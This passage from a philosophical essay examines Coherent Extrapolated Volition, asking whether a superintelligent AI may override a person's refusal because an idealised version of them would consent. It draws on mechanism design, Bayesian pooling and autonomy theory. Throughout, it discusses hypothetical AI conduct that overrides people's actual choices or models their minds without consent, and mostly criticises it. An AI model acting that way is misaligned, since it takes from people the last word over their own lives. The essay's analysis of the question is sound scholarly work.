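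Cai ends up under the rule whether the AI idealises him first or holds a vote, but he is safer with idealisation. If the true chance of harm were 0.9, the corrected Cai would expect to lose 8.5 and would refuse, whereas in a vote Ada and Ben could still outvote him.

Correcting Cai's estimate of the chance of harm does not always change his answer. He breaks even when that chance is one in three. If the true chance were 0.4, he would have been badly wrong about the odds, but after the correction he would still expect to lose 1, so he would refuse whether the AI asked him before or after correcting him.

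The AI could also hold the vote and then let Cai refuse the result. He would know what he was refusing, and he would not need to refuse rules that never passed. But the AI would still have to decide which Cai to ask, since the actual Cai would refuse the result and the corrected one would accept it.

Idealising Cai first does not have to mean overruling him whenever the corrected version disagrees. Yudkowsky writes that a person's immediate decision may lose if their future self would "predictably shriek in horror". A future Cai who learned that he had missed an expected gain of 3.5 would be more likely to shrug. An AI that required horror before overruling anyone could therefore let him stay out. (Whether his idealised consent could justify overruling him is a separate question.)

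### A refusal on principle

Now suppose Cai knows the true odds and expects to benefit, but thinks nobody may impose a rule on him without his agreement. If his principle survives idealisation, he refuses whether he is asked before or after it, so the order no longer matters, and the majority vote still brings him in.

| What the AI does | Cai misjudges the risk | Cai refuses on principle |
|---|---|---|
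| Asks him before idealising him | Out | Out |
| Idealises him, then asks | In, with idealised consent | Out, if the principle survives |
| Takes a majority vote with no later check | In, without asking him | In, without asking him |

The principled Cai has less to fear from idealisation than from Ada and Ben. On reflection, they might come to respect his principle and vote to leave him out. All three procedures would then give the same result, but he would be out because Ada and Ben allowed it.

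But Cai might lose this principle when the AI idealises him. It could rest on a mistaken belief that every collective rule in history ended in tyranny. He might wish he were less stubborn, or lose the principle in a simulation where he grows up alongside Ada and Ben. It would then matter again whether the AI asked him before or after idealising him. Cai may not know which kind of refusal his is, just as Fred mistook his hatred of Steve for a moral reason. To be sure of staying out, Cai needs the AI to ask him before it idealises him, and his answer must bind Ada and Ben.

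### When a participant may walk away

Economists face a similar question of timing in mechanism design, the study of rules for joint decisions among people who each know things the others do not. A participation constraint requires that people be willing to take part, and economists distinguish three kinds by how much people know when they decide. An ex ante constraint applies before people know their own circumstances, an interim constraint applies when they know their own but not other people's, and an ex post constraint applies once they know everything, including the result.

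Suppose three people know that a rule will make one of them worse off by 6 and each of the others better off by 5, but do not yet know who will lose. Each expects to gain 4/3, so all three agree ex ante. Once one of them learns that he is the loser, he would rather leave, so the interim constraint fails.

Galavotti, Muto and Oyama (2008), in *On Efficient Partnership Dissolution under Ex Post Individual Rationality*, compare interim and ex post constraints for partners who are splitting up. The partner who values the business most should get all of it and compensate the other. Suppose two equal partners could each value the business at anything from nothing to £1 million, with every amount equally likely. One of them values it at £600,000, so his half is worth £300,000 to him. Under a standard payment scheme he can expect about £347,000, so he agrees to take part. But if his partner turns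 out to value the business at £620,000, he gives up his half for only £12,200 and regrets agreeing, even though he was right to agree given what he knew at the time.

The payment scheme that Galavotti and colleagues propose would give him about £303,900 in that case. With two equal partners, the scheme leaves neither worse off for taking part, provided that information that raises one partner's valuation does not also raise the other's. They point out that any scheme that satisfies everyone ex post also satisfies them at the interim stage, but a scheme that satisfies everyone at the interim stage may not satisfy them ex post.

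The Cai who misjudges the risk refuses at the interim stage, while the corrected Cai accepts, though one time in ten he will suffer the harm and wish he had stayed out. Suppose Ada and Ben promise to compensate him fully if that happens, so that his worst result is 0. He then expects to gain 0.2 × 5 = 1 by his own odds and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 by the true odds. He accepts either way, so it makes no difference whether the AI asks him before or after correcting him. Ada and Ben give up 1 on average by making this promise. It would not change the principled Cai's answer, because he does not object to the risk.

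A right to quit is different from a guarantee that nobody will want to. Compte and Jehiel note in *On Quitting Rights in Mechanism Design* that people can refuse to sign a contract and can often leave after signing. Most employees are free to resign, while their employers are less free to replace them. Late exits have drawbacks, partly because people can give false information and then quit if it works out badly. *Conflict with Quitting Rights* models a dispute that could go to court. If either side can quit the negotiations at any stage, no settlement without outside money can guarantee both sides what they would get from fighting.

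Faynzilberg (1997), in *Participation Rights and Mechanism Design*, distinguishes a right of exit, which lets people decline to take part, from a right of entry, which lets them insist on taking part. He argues that the usual participation constraint grants both rights, because it makes participation voluntary and guarantees everyone a place. In these terms, CEV gives every living person a right of entry but no right of exit. On Faynzilberg's account, a right of exit also obliges the designer not to interfere with whatever people do instead. That would be a large commitment for a superintelligence that is changing the world around the people who opt out.

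In these economic models, a later chance to leave usually protects a participant better, because she knows more by the time she uses it. In CEV, a later chance can protect her less. She may have learned nothing new while the AI corrected its model of her, and the AI may use that model to determine her answer instead of asking her.

### Refusing to be modelled

Suppose Cai's principle is that the AI may not model his mind. If the AI modelled his mind to find out whether he means it, it would break the principle in the process, like someone reading a diary to find out whether its owner minds people reading it.

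The modelling could be very intrusive. Yudkowsky says the AI is trying to approximate what would happen if someone inserted new knowledge into your mind, had you think for a year, and saw what you believed after growing up for fifty years. The AI could test Cai's sincerity with a much simpler model, but he has not agreed to that either.

The same problem affects the shutdown that Yudkowsky expects if humanity turns out not to want to be predicted by a machine. Shutting down is enough if people object only to what the AI would do with its predictions, but not if they object to the predictions themselves, because the AI has already made them by then.

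The AI could ask whether Cai would still refuse if he understood the consequences, and then whether he would stand by that answer after more thought, but each question requires more modelling. To stop this regress, the AI needs an answer that does not depend on another prediction, and the obvious candidate is what Cai actually says. Yudkowsky's rule that extrapolation has to start from the current self gives some support to this, although he does not draw that conclusion.

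Yudkowsky does face a comparable problem with simulations detailed enough to be people. The AI might have to avoid making them, which could limit how accurately it predicts individuals, bias its results, or stop it from predicting what people would decide about which simulations are sentient. It cannot wait for extrapolated humanity to decide which simulations are acceptable, because it needs acceptable simulations to predict that decision. In 2004 he left this problem open and told readers to ask him again in a year. But the programmers would need to set at least a provisional limit on simulations before the AI started, and they could extend it to cover people's refusals to be modelled.

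If the AI did not model Cai, its statistical picture of humanity would be almost as accurate. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that is 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree with some proposition.

If the AI takes people at their word, it will sometimes accept a refusal that someone made under threat or without understanding it. It could reduce these mistakes by talking to Cai in private, explaining what he would lose, and asking him again next month. Even a conversation requires some modelling, because nobody can understand a sentence without guessing what the speaker means. An AI with no model of Cai would not know that he had refused. But he can still ask the AI to go by what he says and does, and not to work out what he would say if he were different.

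## Does it matter whether people are idealised before or after their preferences are combined?

Extrapolation and aggregation generally do not commute, meaning that the result depends on which is done first. Similarly, adding 3 to 10 and then doubling gives 26, but doubling 10 and then adding 3 gives 23. Yudkowsky defines coherence as agreement among volitions that the AI has already extrapolated, so CEV idealises people before it combines their preferences. An AI that combined people's present preferences and then tried to improve the result could reach a different answer, even if nobody had asked to be left out.

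### A dam that everybody wants

Dora and Emil farm on the same plain, and a proposed dam upstream would make their fields either wetter or drier. Dora grows rice and wants them wetter, while Emil grows lavender and wants them drier. Dora assigns a probability of 0.9 to the fields becoming wetter, and Emil assigns 0.9 to them becoming drier. Suppose each values the effect they want at 1, the opposite effect at −1 and no dam at 0. Each then expects a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 from the dam, so both support it.

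An AI that combined their preferences at this point would find strong, unanimous agreement. If it told them the truth first, one would gain 1 from the dam and the other would lose 1, so they would no longer agree. This happens whichever of them is right about the water.

The AI can't easily combine Dora's and Emil's preferences first and make the correction later. The combined result is only that both want the dam, which includes no belief about water to correct. The AI would have to go back to what each of them believes and wants, and it would then be idealising them separately.

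Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, because people agree on what to do for conflicting reasons. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some hope it will end a way of life they consider backward, and the rest expect it to bring a few conveniences without changing that way of life. Mongin thinks that an international body should not treat their agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge. He concludes only that the conflicting reasons leave open whether the bridge is a good idea.

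Nobody in the example is irrational, so thinking harder may not help on its own. Dora and Emil could reflect for years and still disagree about the water if the evidence did not settle it. Yudkowsky's idealising condition "knew more" would expose their disagreement, but "thought faster" might not.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5. Each is also 85 per cent sure that he will win, so he expects 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.1. They cannot both be right, and if the chances are really even, each should expect −2. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that society cannot use the men's agreement to justify a duel, not that society should stop it.

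A joint decision may still have some authority. Mongin allows that a unanimous vote can make a decision legitimate even when the voters' preferences differ. If Dora and Emil both signed a contract for the dam, they could cite it to justify the decision, but an AI that had only inferred their preferences would have no such agreement to cite.

### Giving the group its own beliefs and values

The AI could instead combine people's beliefs into a group belief and their values into a group value, and then give the group new information as if it were one person. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* that, under certain conditions, the group's beliefs must be those of a single member, whatever everyone else believes. They assume that the group maximises expected utility, that its beliefs depend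 only on the members' beliefs, and that its values depend only on the members' values. The group must also adopt any belief that all its members share, and its choices must be Pareto optimal, so it may not choose an option if another would suit some members better and none worse.

The dam helps to explain why. If the group gives Dora and Emil equal weight, it assigns each effect a probability of 0.5 and a value of 0, so it is indifferent to a dam that they both want. To favour the dam, it has to give more weight to the same person in both beliefs and values. Suppose that person is Dora.

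A slight lean is not enough for other projects. Suppose that, with another dam, wetter fields are again worth 1 to Dora and −1 to Emil, but drier fields are worth 8 to Emil and −8 to Dora. Dora expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.1, and Emil expects 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 1 = 7.1, so both want this dam too. A group that leans towards Dora's values will support it only if the group's probability of wetter fields is above 8/9. As the 8 rises towards 9, Dora and Emil both remain in favour, but the probability the group needs rises towards 0.9, which is Dora's own. So the group can respect every agreement between them only by believing what Dora believes.

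Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved a related result for a single fixed set of individual preferences. He assumed that the members and the group all satisfy Savage's axioms, which make each one's choices consistent with one set of probabilities and one set of utilities. He also assumed that the probabilities are non-atomic, meaning that any event with positive probability can be divided into smaller events with positive probability, and that the group prefers whatever every member strictly prefers (the weak Pareto principle). Under these assumptions, the group must adopt one member's probabilities or one member's utilities.

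The strong Pareto principle also requires the group to be indifferent when everybody is, and to adopt a member's strict preference when nobody prefers the opposite. No solution satisfies this principle. Both results depend on technical restrictions, including affine independence, which roughly excludes cases where one person's probabilities or utilities are a weighted mixture of other people's. Without that restriction, less trivial solutions may exist.

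Mongin reports that most writers would give up the Pareto principle rather than the group's consistency. Gilboa and colleagues give up only part of it. They require the group to respect a shared indifference between two options only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of each option's outcomes. They prove that a group satisfies this condition exactly when its probabilities are a weighted sum of its members' probabilities and its utilities are a weighted sum of their utilities. With equal weights, such a group is indifferent to the first dam and values the duel at −2.

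An AI could educate this group after combining its members' preferences, but it would depart from what they all want before correcting anyone's beliefs. Combining preferences first therefore does not guarantee that the AI follows the preferences people actually have.

People can also share a belief for conflicting reasons. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, imagines that everybody opposes Brexit because they expect it to harm the economy. Some expect harm because they believe government advisers predicted it and were right, others because they believe the advisers denied it and were wrong. An AI that checked only whether people shared the belief about the economy would miss this conflict.

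Even common beliefs may not remove every conflict. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers people who reserve judgement because they have a set of possible probabilities in mind rather than a single one. Even when everyone has the same set, a counterpart of the Pareto principle is incompatible with respecting their tastes.

### Learning before and after pooling

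The order can matter even if the AI combines only beliefs. Suppose one person gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.1. Both then receive evidence four times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies each person's odds by 4, from 1:1 to 4:1 and from 1:9 to 4:9. Their probabilities become 0.8 and about 0.31, and the simple average of these is about 0.55. If the AI averages first, it starts with 0.3, or odds of 3:7. The evidence raises these odds to 12:7, or a probability of about 0.63. A group that acts whenever the probability exceeds 0.6 would therefore act only if the AI averaged first.

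Geometric averaging removes this difference. For a yes-or-no hypothesis, this means multiplying the two people's odds and taking the square root. If the AI pools first, it gets odds of √(1 × 1/9) = 1/3, which the evidence raises to 4/3. If the people update first, the AI also gets √(4 × 4/9) = 4/3, a probability of about 0.57. The order doesn't matter because multiplying both people's odds by 4 also multiplies their geometric average by 4.

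*Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) studies pooling methods that give a group the same probabilities whether it pools before or after updating. It calls these methods externally Bayesian, a term taken from Albert Madansky's 1964 work. The paper identifies every formula with this property and gives conditions under which the group's opinion is proportional to the geometric average of its members' opinions.

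A method that removes one order effect may leave another. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) ask when it matters which of two peers you consult first, given that changing one opinion also affects your opinions on other matters. The order doesn't matter under a rule called upco, which multiplies the odds, but it can under geometric averaging, which also takes a root of the product. However, upco's result depends on whether people receive shared evidence before or after their opinions are combined. If both have already updated on the evidence, multiplying their odds counts it twice.

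| Pooling method | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Geometric average | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Upco | 0.64 | 0.31 |

The AI could also use a set of probabilities instead of a single number. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, pool people's opinions into such a set and find that, for several ways of updating, the result is the same whether people update before or after pooling. In the example, the set runs from 0.1 to 0.5 before the evidence and from about 0.31 to 0.8 after it. The disadvantage is that a group with a threshold of 0.6 still does not know whether to act. That indecision may suit CEV, since Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open where it cannot predict what people will choose.

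Pooling people's answers can also lose what they know. In an example of Mongin's, two people each draw a ball from an urn with few white balls, look at it privately and put it back. Suppose that one ball in ten is white and that both people happen to draw one. Each puts the probability that they have drawn an even number of white balls between them at 0.1, because the other would have to have drawn white too. Any average of their answers is also 0.1, but anyone who knew about both draws would be certain that the number was even. For "knew more" to work here, the AI has to tell each person what the other knows before it combines their answers.

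Dietrich extends the question from beliefs to preferences with another version of the duel, in which one of the men may have a superior weapon. Both men then learn that he does not. If the AI averages their values and their updated beliefs, the duel has a group value of −0.19. If it averages their values and beliefs before they learn this and then updates the group's beliefs, the value is +0.08. The group therefore approves of the duel only if the AI averages before updating.

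Dietrich proves that, with people's values fixed, only one family of continuous rules avoids such reversals while respecting shared indifference among people whose beliefs are all the same. These rules combine values by weighted sums and beliefs geometrically. (The result does not hold if the model has exactly two possible states of the world.)

This is only an analogy for extrapolating values, because Dietrich's people learn facts and keep their values, whereas CEV would also make people more like those they wish they were. There is no equivalent of Bayes' rule for how ten more years of growing up should change what someone cares about. No average, geometric or otherwise, is known to give the same result whether values are extrapolated before or after they are combined. Still, the order can matter even in the simplest case, where people only learn a fact, which is a reason not to assume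 that it is harmless in CEV.

### Do people agree more once they know more?

Yudkowsky expects extrapolation to increase agreement. Some disputes rest on different guesses about facts, some on poor solutions that people would abandon after more thought, and some on impulses that people would rather not have. Dora and Emil would have the first kind of dispute if they both wanted wetter fields but disagreed about whether the dam would make them wetter. Dora would value the dam at 0.8 and Emil at −0.8, and they would agree once they knew the truth.

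Knowledge increases agreement when people share values but disagree about facts, and reduces it when people want opposite effects but mistakes about facts have hidden the conflict. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on the first kind of case being more common or more important, and he does not measure either.

Yudkowsky's point about goodwill holds even if nobody is mistaken about the facts. Suppose ten people belong to two feuding groups of five, and everyone wishes their own group well and the other group ill. Each person then has five supporters, counting themselves, and five enemies, so the wishes cancel out. If all ten came to wish everybody well, each would have ten supporters. He names Gandhi and Martin Luther King as people whose wishes add up like this, and compares them to the photons in a laser.

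Wishing someone well doesn't determine what is good for them, though. Nine people who love a woman might all want to free her from a religion she intends to keep. Their wishes would be coherent, and the AI would be more likely to act on them than on the wishes of two groups who hated each other.

Stuart Armstrong, who writes about AI safety, expects extrapolation to increase the differences between people. In *CEV*, a forum post that sets coherence against extrapolation, he gives the example of a Christian fundamentalist, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian. You could predict little from their ideologies about whether they are polite or rude in everyday life, more about how they vote and which charities they support, and most about how they would redesign the universe if they had complete power. The universe that one of them considered ideal would often be hell for the others.

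Becoming "more the people we wished we were" draws on these large ideals, so Armstrong expects agreement to become harder as the AI extrapolates further. He would rather construct humanity's coherent volition first and then extrapolate it.

A commenter below the post, apparently Yudkowsky, disputed this picture of extrapolation. He said the AI would predict what a fundamentalist would choose if he expected the same events as the AI does, in concrete situations he would live through. It would not tell him that God does not exist and model him shouting back. This would mostly take ideological thinking out of the prediction. When Armstrong asked if this had always been the plan, the commenter answered that he had not formulated the issue explicitly at the time, and that he was still unsure how to balance people's verbal decisions against their urges.

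The reply works well for factual knowledge, but less well for the wish to be a better person. If one person hopes to become a saint and another a revolutionary, both may picture their future in concrete detail and still become different kinds of people.

Armstrong's order also has a problem, which another reader's comment suggests. Ordinary social life makes people behave alike, but it does not necessarily make them value the same things. A libertarian and a Marxist may run a food bank together because one hopes charity will replace taxes and the other hopes solidarity will replace private property. An AI that combined their preferences first would find that they both support the food bank. If it then tried to extrapolate this into a view about taxes, it would have to choose between their reasons. The everyday agreement that Armstrong wants to preserve may therefore be spurious unanimity.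 He is still right that it is worth having, because the two can feed people for years without resolving their other disagreements.

People also tend to expect that extrapolation will make their opponents agree with them. A commenter on the post parodies this by saying that those who reject his ideology had bad childhoods or haven't learned the necessary maths, and will get over it in the CEV. To argue that bitter opponents could accept the same procedure, Yudkowsky imagines cautious al-Qaeda programmers who want the AI to extrapolate far enough for everyone to see the light of Islam. But if each side accepts the procedure because it expects to win, most sides will be disappointed.

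Yudkowsky allows that people's volitions may not cohere, and says the AI must not force them to. Sarma (2017) adds in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that people need not agree about everything if there are enough resources. Two people who each want an apple have no conflict if there are two apples. This would make Armstrong's divergence less dangerous, except where one person's ideal is that nobody should eat apples.

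### Growing up together

Armstrong's proposal treats extrapolation and combination as separate steps, but CEV does not fully separate them. People in the extrapolation are supposed to have "grown up farther together", so the AI has to predict how they would influence each other. Yudkowsky writes that the AI tries to extrapolate the volition of a population, not of any one individual. It may ignore some social influences, such as the pull of the most appealing trash-talk television show, if they are not worth following according to people's volitions. Armstrong thinks growing up together only obscures how hard it is to reconcile people.

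Suppose Ada, Ben and Cai rate a proposed rule at 8, 6 and 1 out of 10, and that anyone at 6 or above supports it. The rule would pass today by two to one. As a crude model of growing up together, assume that each person's rating moves halfway towards their group's average. If all three grow up together, the average is 5 and Ben ends up at 5.5, so he no longer supports the rule. If the AI leaves Cai out of the others' simulated lives, their average is 7 and Ben ends up at 6.5, so he still supports it.

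| Where the AI includes Cai | Ada | Ben | Cai | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the simulation and the vote | 6.5 | 5.5 | 3 | Fails, 1 to 2 |
| In the simulation only | 6.5 | 5.5 | Not counted | Tied, 1 to 1 |
| In neither | 7.5 | 6.5 | Absent | Passes, 2 to 0 |

By opting out of the whole extrapolation, Cai gives up both his vote and his chance to persuade Ben. If the rule still applied to him, he would have helped to bring it about by leaving. In other circumstances, Ada and Ben might become more set in their views when faced with a stubborn objector, and Cai would do better to stay away. Either way, his absence changes who Ada and Ben become, so the AI must decide whether he is part of their lives before it can work out what they would want.

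The AI could let Ada and Ben grow up alongside Cai as he is now. They would still end at 6.5 and 5.5, while Cai would stay at 1. This would suit someone who refuses idealisation but wants to be heard, though not someone who refuses to be modelled at all, since the AI would have to model him to predict how the others would respond.

In the same model, people can converge without learning anything, which is a reason to be careful about convergence. If Ada, Ben and Cai all move halfway to their average five times, the gap between Ada and Cai shrinks from 7 to about 0.2. If they move only a quarter of the way each time, the gap is still about 1.7. The amount of agreement the AI found would therefore depend on how strongly it assumed that people influence each other. An overestimate could make a lasting disagreement look like consensus, and a dissenter would lose the most because she starts furthest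 from the average.

### What each order means for a dissenter

If the AI idealises people first, it can find people who would object but don't know it yet. Suppose the dam will make the fields wetter. Emil supports it today, but his volition would oppose it, so the AI could no longer claim that everyone wants it. If a woman objects because of a factual mistake, the AI would count her in favour while she was still protesting, as it would the Cai who misjudged the risk.

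If the AI combines people's preferences before idealising them, it counts her protest as it stands, but that protest may still be too weak to prevent agreement among billions of others. Once the AI has formed a group volition, it extrapolates from that and no longer has a separate volition of hers to consult. She might share a general wish to care for the sick and later find that the AI has extrapolated it into compulsory treatment for ageing. The AI would have counted her as a supporter at the start, and this order would not require it to ask her again.

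A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests that the AI should act for a group only on what the group's current mind and its extrapolated mind have in common. Dora and Emil's dam would fail this test, because they agree on it now but would not after learning the truth. A plan that the mistaken woman rejects today would also fail, if the group's current mind had to include her agreement. But the test could also let present prejudice block a change. Under a strict version, slaveholders in 1800 could have blocked abolition until they changed their minds.

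Without such a strict requirement, neither order exempts one person from a plan that goes ahead for everyone else. The order affects how much agreement the AI finds and whose objections it can detect. Exempting someone requires a separate check for refusals. Because people are extrapolated partly together, the AI would also have to decide whether the person who refuses remains part of the others' simulated lives.

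## Is it paternalistic to overrule a refusal because the person would change their mind?

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. Yudkowsky warns against it in the part of his essay on the moral hazard of "volitionism". In everyday life, he writes, a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree," his friends should accept that, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yet CEV may act on medium-distance volitions, which Fred does not yet accept, so it could overrule him where his friends may not.

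### What a genie may do that a friend may not

Yudkowsky gives two reasons for restraining the friend. People are too unreliable at judging what someone else would want, and they evolved too strong a tendency to meddle in other people's lives "for their own good". Both are faults in whoever does the extrapolating. A superintelligence might predict Fred far better than a friend could, and its programmers could try to build it without an urge to meddle. If these were the only reasons to let Fred decide, such an AI could overrule him.

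Yudkowsky then imagines a genie that explains to Fred why his wish is dangerous, but grants it anyway once Fred indignantly orders it to stop talking back. Yudkowsky doesn't think this genie is helping Fred, and he sees little moral difference between murder by genie bottle and murder by bullet. He concludes that humans and genies need different precautions.

The example shows that a powerful assistant should sometimes disobey. But Fred is asking the genie to do something, and declining leaves his situation unchanged. A woman who refuses to live under a rule is asking the AI not to do something to her. A doctor may decline to prescribe a drug she thinks would kill her patient, but that gives her no right to inject him against his will with one she thinks would save him. So the genie could be right to disobey Fred even if the AI would be wrong to overrule the woman.

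Yudkowsky mentions *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots protect people from death and distress but disregard their liberty, and he counts that future as lost. He says CEV would take people's wish for freedom into account, though only in its extrapolated form.

### Refusals that rest on a mistake

The case for overruling people begins with an example from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought a bystander could seize him without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river.

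Soft paternalism allows interference with a choice that is not fully voluntary, for example because the person is delirious or mistaken about the facts. Hard paternalism also allows interference with voluntary, informed choices. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defended soft paternalism and rejected hard paternalism. He also thought it was permissible to stop someone briefly to find out whether their choice was voluntary. If a man already knows that a bridge has rotten planks and wants to cross anyway, a soft paternalist lets him.

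Some refusals of CEV would rest on mistakes like this. Suppose a woman refuses because she wrongly believes that the AI will reveal her thoughts to her neighbours. Like Cai when he had the odds wrong, she would drop her refusal if she knew the truth, so holding her to it would be like handing Fred the empty box.

But the bystander seizes the man only because he can't warn him. In the version in Enoch's *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), the two people share no language and the interpreter has not arrived. A superintelligence would rarely have that excuse. It could tell the woman that her thoughts will stay private, show her the evidence and ask again. She might then agree, which would give it her actual consent, or still refuse for some other reason. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want CEV to apply "emergency first aid" to civilisation and not decide their futures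 for them. In an emergency there may be no time to ask, but this excuses acting without consent only while the emergency lasts.

Mill also distinguished certain harm from a risk of harm. If the bridge might hold, only the man can judge whether crossing is worth the risk, so other people should warn him but let him cross, unless he is a child or unable to think clearly. Predictions about what someone would want after years of reflection are seldom certain, so under Mill's rule the AI would usually have to warn people and leave the decision to them.

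Taylor argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that neither ignorance nor false beliefs compromise a person's autonomy with respect to a decision. Soft paternalists, by contrast, often say that a mistaken choice is not fully the person's own. On Taylor's view, Fred acts autonomously when he picks the empty box, even though he chooses badly. A friend still has a good reason to tell him where the diamond is, because Fred wants it. But an AI that overruled Fred could not claim to be restoring his autonomy. It would have to appeal to his welfare, as hard paternalists do.

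### Consent that nobody gave

The AI might instead claim that the woman would have consented if she had known more or thought for longer. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent. Shapira's claim that CEV already contains enough consent must mean something like this, since nobody has been asked.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the classic objection to relying on hypothetical consent. He was criticising John Rawls, who had argued for principles of justice by asking what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. Adapting Dworkin's remark, Enoch writes that hypothetical consent is "not a pale form of an actual consent; it is no consent at all". Consent is a power to permit things, and it has no effect until someone uses it. Enoch compares hypothetical consent to water that would have been there in other circumstances, which can't quench thirst.

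He also considers the objection that hypothetical consent adds no justification of its own. An unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion, and she would agree to it because she wants to live and finish what she has started. Those seem to be good reasons to treat her, whether or not she would have consented. Similarly, if a woman's idealised self would accept a rule because it would make her happier, an AI that cites this consent may only be saying that the rule is good for her, which brings back the charge of paternalism.

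Enoch nevertheless thinks that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. He compares this patient with an unconscious Christian Scientist whose religion forbids transfusions. Neither can consent, and living might be equally good for both, but he is sure that treating one differs morally from treating the other. The obvious explanation is that only one of them would have agreed. Some might object that the first patient's reasons for consenting, not her hypothetical consent itself, justify treating her. Enoch replies that the doctor doesn't need to know those reasons. She might have consented because she feared death, trusted doctors or wanted to finish a philosophy paper, and the treatment would be permissible in each case.

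This reply works better for some hypothetical conditions than for others. The bystander at the bridge needs to know only that the man would turn back if he knew about the planks. But asking what someone would accept if he were rational may just be another way of asking what there is good reason to do, in which case his hypothetical consent adds nothing. So Yudkowsky's "knew more" condition is easier to defend as a form of consent than any of his conditions that assume good judgement.

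Enoch's next patient refuses a transfusion because he is afraid of needles. Enoch thinks it is worse to override the Christian Scientist, even if both patients want equally strongly to avoid the transfusion. The anxious man may see his fear as something to get over. The Christian Scientist wants to have her commitment and to be guided by it, so treating her against it is an assault on her self. This supports Yudkowsky's decision to leave Fred's hatred of Steve out of Fred's volition, because Fred himself wants to be rid of it, but it gives much less support to removing a principle that Fred stands by.

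Overruling a refusal can still be paternalistic even if the person is glad afterwards. Enoch supposes that the believer wakes up, learns about the transfusion and is happy with it, perhaps because her religion forbids receiving one but doesn't consider it bad to have had one. He still thinks treating her was more problematic than treating the anxious man. An AI therefore can't justify imposing something on people merely by predicting, even correctly, that they will be glad of it later.

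### Who gets the salt

Enoch explains these judgements by separating two concerns that are both called autonomy. Nonalienation means living in line with one's own deep commitments. Sovereignty means having the last word on certain matters, whatever one's commitments are. He illustrates sovereignty with his daughter, who sometimes keeps the salt from him because she worries about his health. He appreciates her concern and understands the risk, but sometimes he insists. If she still refuses, she infringes on his autonomy, even though none of his deep commitments is at stake.

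Hypothetical consent can answer the concern about alienation by showing that a person is being treated in line with what matters to them, but it can't answer the concern about sovereignty. If the decision about the salt is Enoch's and he has made it, it doesn't matter what he would have decided in other conditions.

The salt example also raises an objection that Yudkowsky's two reasons for restraining a friend don't cover. The daughter is sincerely concerned and may be right about the health risk, but Enoch can still object because it is his dinner. An AI that made no mistakes and had no wish to meddle would face the same objection from a woman who says that the decision is hers. In a later article, Enoch writes that people live more autonomously the more control they have over their lives. An AI that perfectly predicted and carried out all her choices might give her the life she would have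 chosen, but she would have little control over it.

A person's consent can also depend on being asked. Enoch takes an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil in which an absent colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your borrowing it without asking. An AI could correctly predict the colleague's "yes" and still wrong him by acting on it without asking.

Sovereignty does not make every refusal final. Enoch thinks that what a person would have agreed to can never make sex permissible when they actually refuse. He is less sure about medicine, and allows that it may be permissible to give the anxious man his transfusion even while the man is awake and refusing. His argument therefore supports a woman's refusal most strongly on matters where she should have the last word, and someone still has to say which matters those are. He also notes that people may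 not want the state to diagnose their deep commitments. They could have the same worry about a superintelligence.

### Advice from a better-informed self

A related tradition in philosophy treats the improved self as an adviser. Peter Railton argued in 1986 that what is good for a person is roughly what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of them would want for them as they actually are. The adviser might want different things for itself. For example, an adviser who knows every road has no use for a map, but would want the lost person it advises to have one.

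Asking someone's idealised self for advice about the actual person could give a different answer from asking what the idealised self would choose. Suppose a woman refuses a collective rule. Her idealised self might happily live under it but still advise the AI to leave the actual woman out, because the actual woman would hate having the rule forced on her. An AI that asked for advice could thus respect refusals that it would override if it asked only what the idealised self would choose.

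Critics doubt that such an adviser could speak for the person. David Sobel questioned whether one mind could know from the inside what many different lives are like, since living one life can spoil the appreciation of another. Connie Rosati argued that so much information could change a person's character, and the actual person would then have no particular reason to accept the adviser's judgement. A monk might fairly suspect that an adviser who has also lived as a gambler, a general and a film star can no longer appreciate silence as he does. Yudkowsky similarly doubts whether the hunter-gatherer Fred would recognise his future selves.

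*Why Idealize?* (Enoch, 2005) asks why a theory should turn to improved versions of people. Enoch's later reply to Sobel, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, points out that many philosophers explain values through human responses but rarely count all actual responses. His test is whether the reason for idealising fits the original reason for consulting people. A theory fails this test if it starts from what people actually value and switches to improved people only to escape counterexamples.

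The dissertation *Ideals From A Distance* defends idealisation, the practice of appealing to what rational or fully informed versions of us would endorse. Dorsey claims that subjectivism, the view that a person's own attitudes determine what is good for them, requires idealising those attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists think. These views may be right about what is good for a person, but it would not follow that anyone else may impose it on her, just as the daughter can be right about salt without being entitled to ration it.

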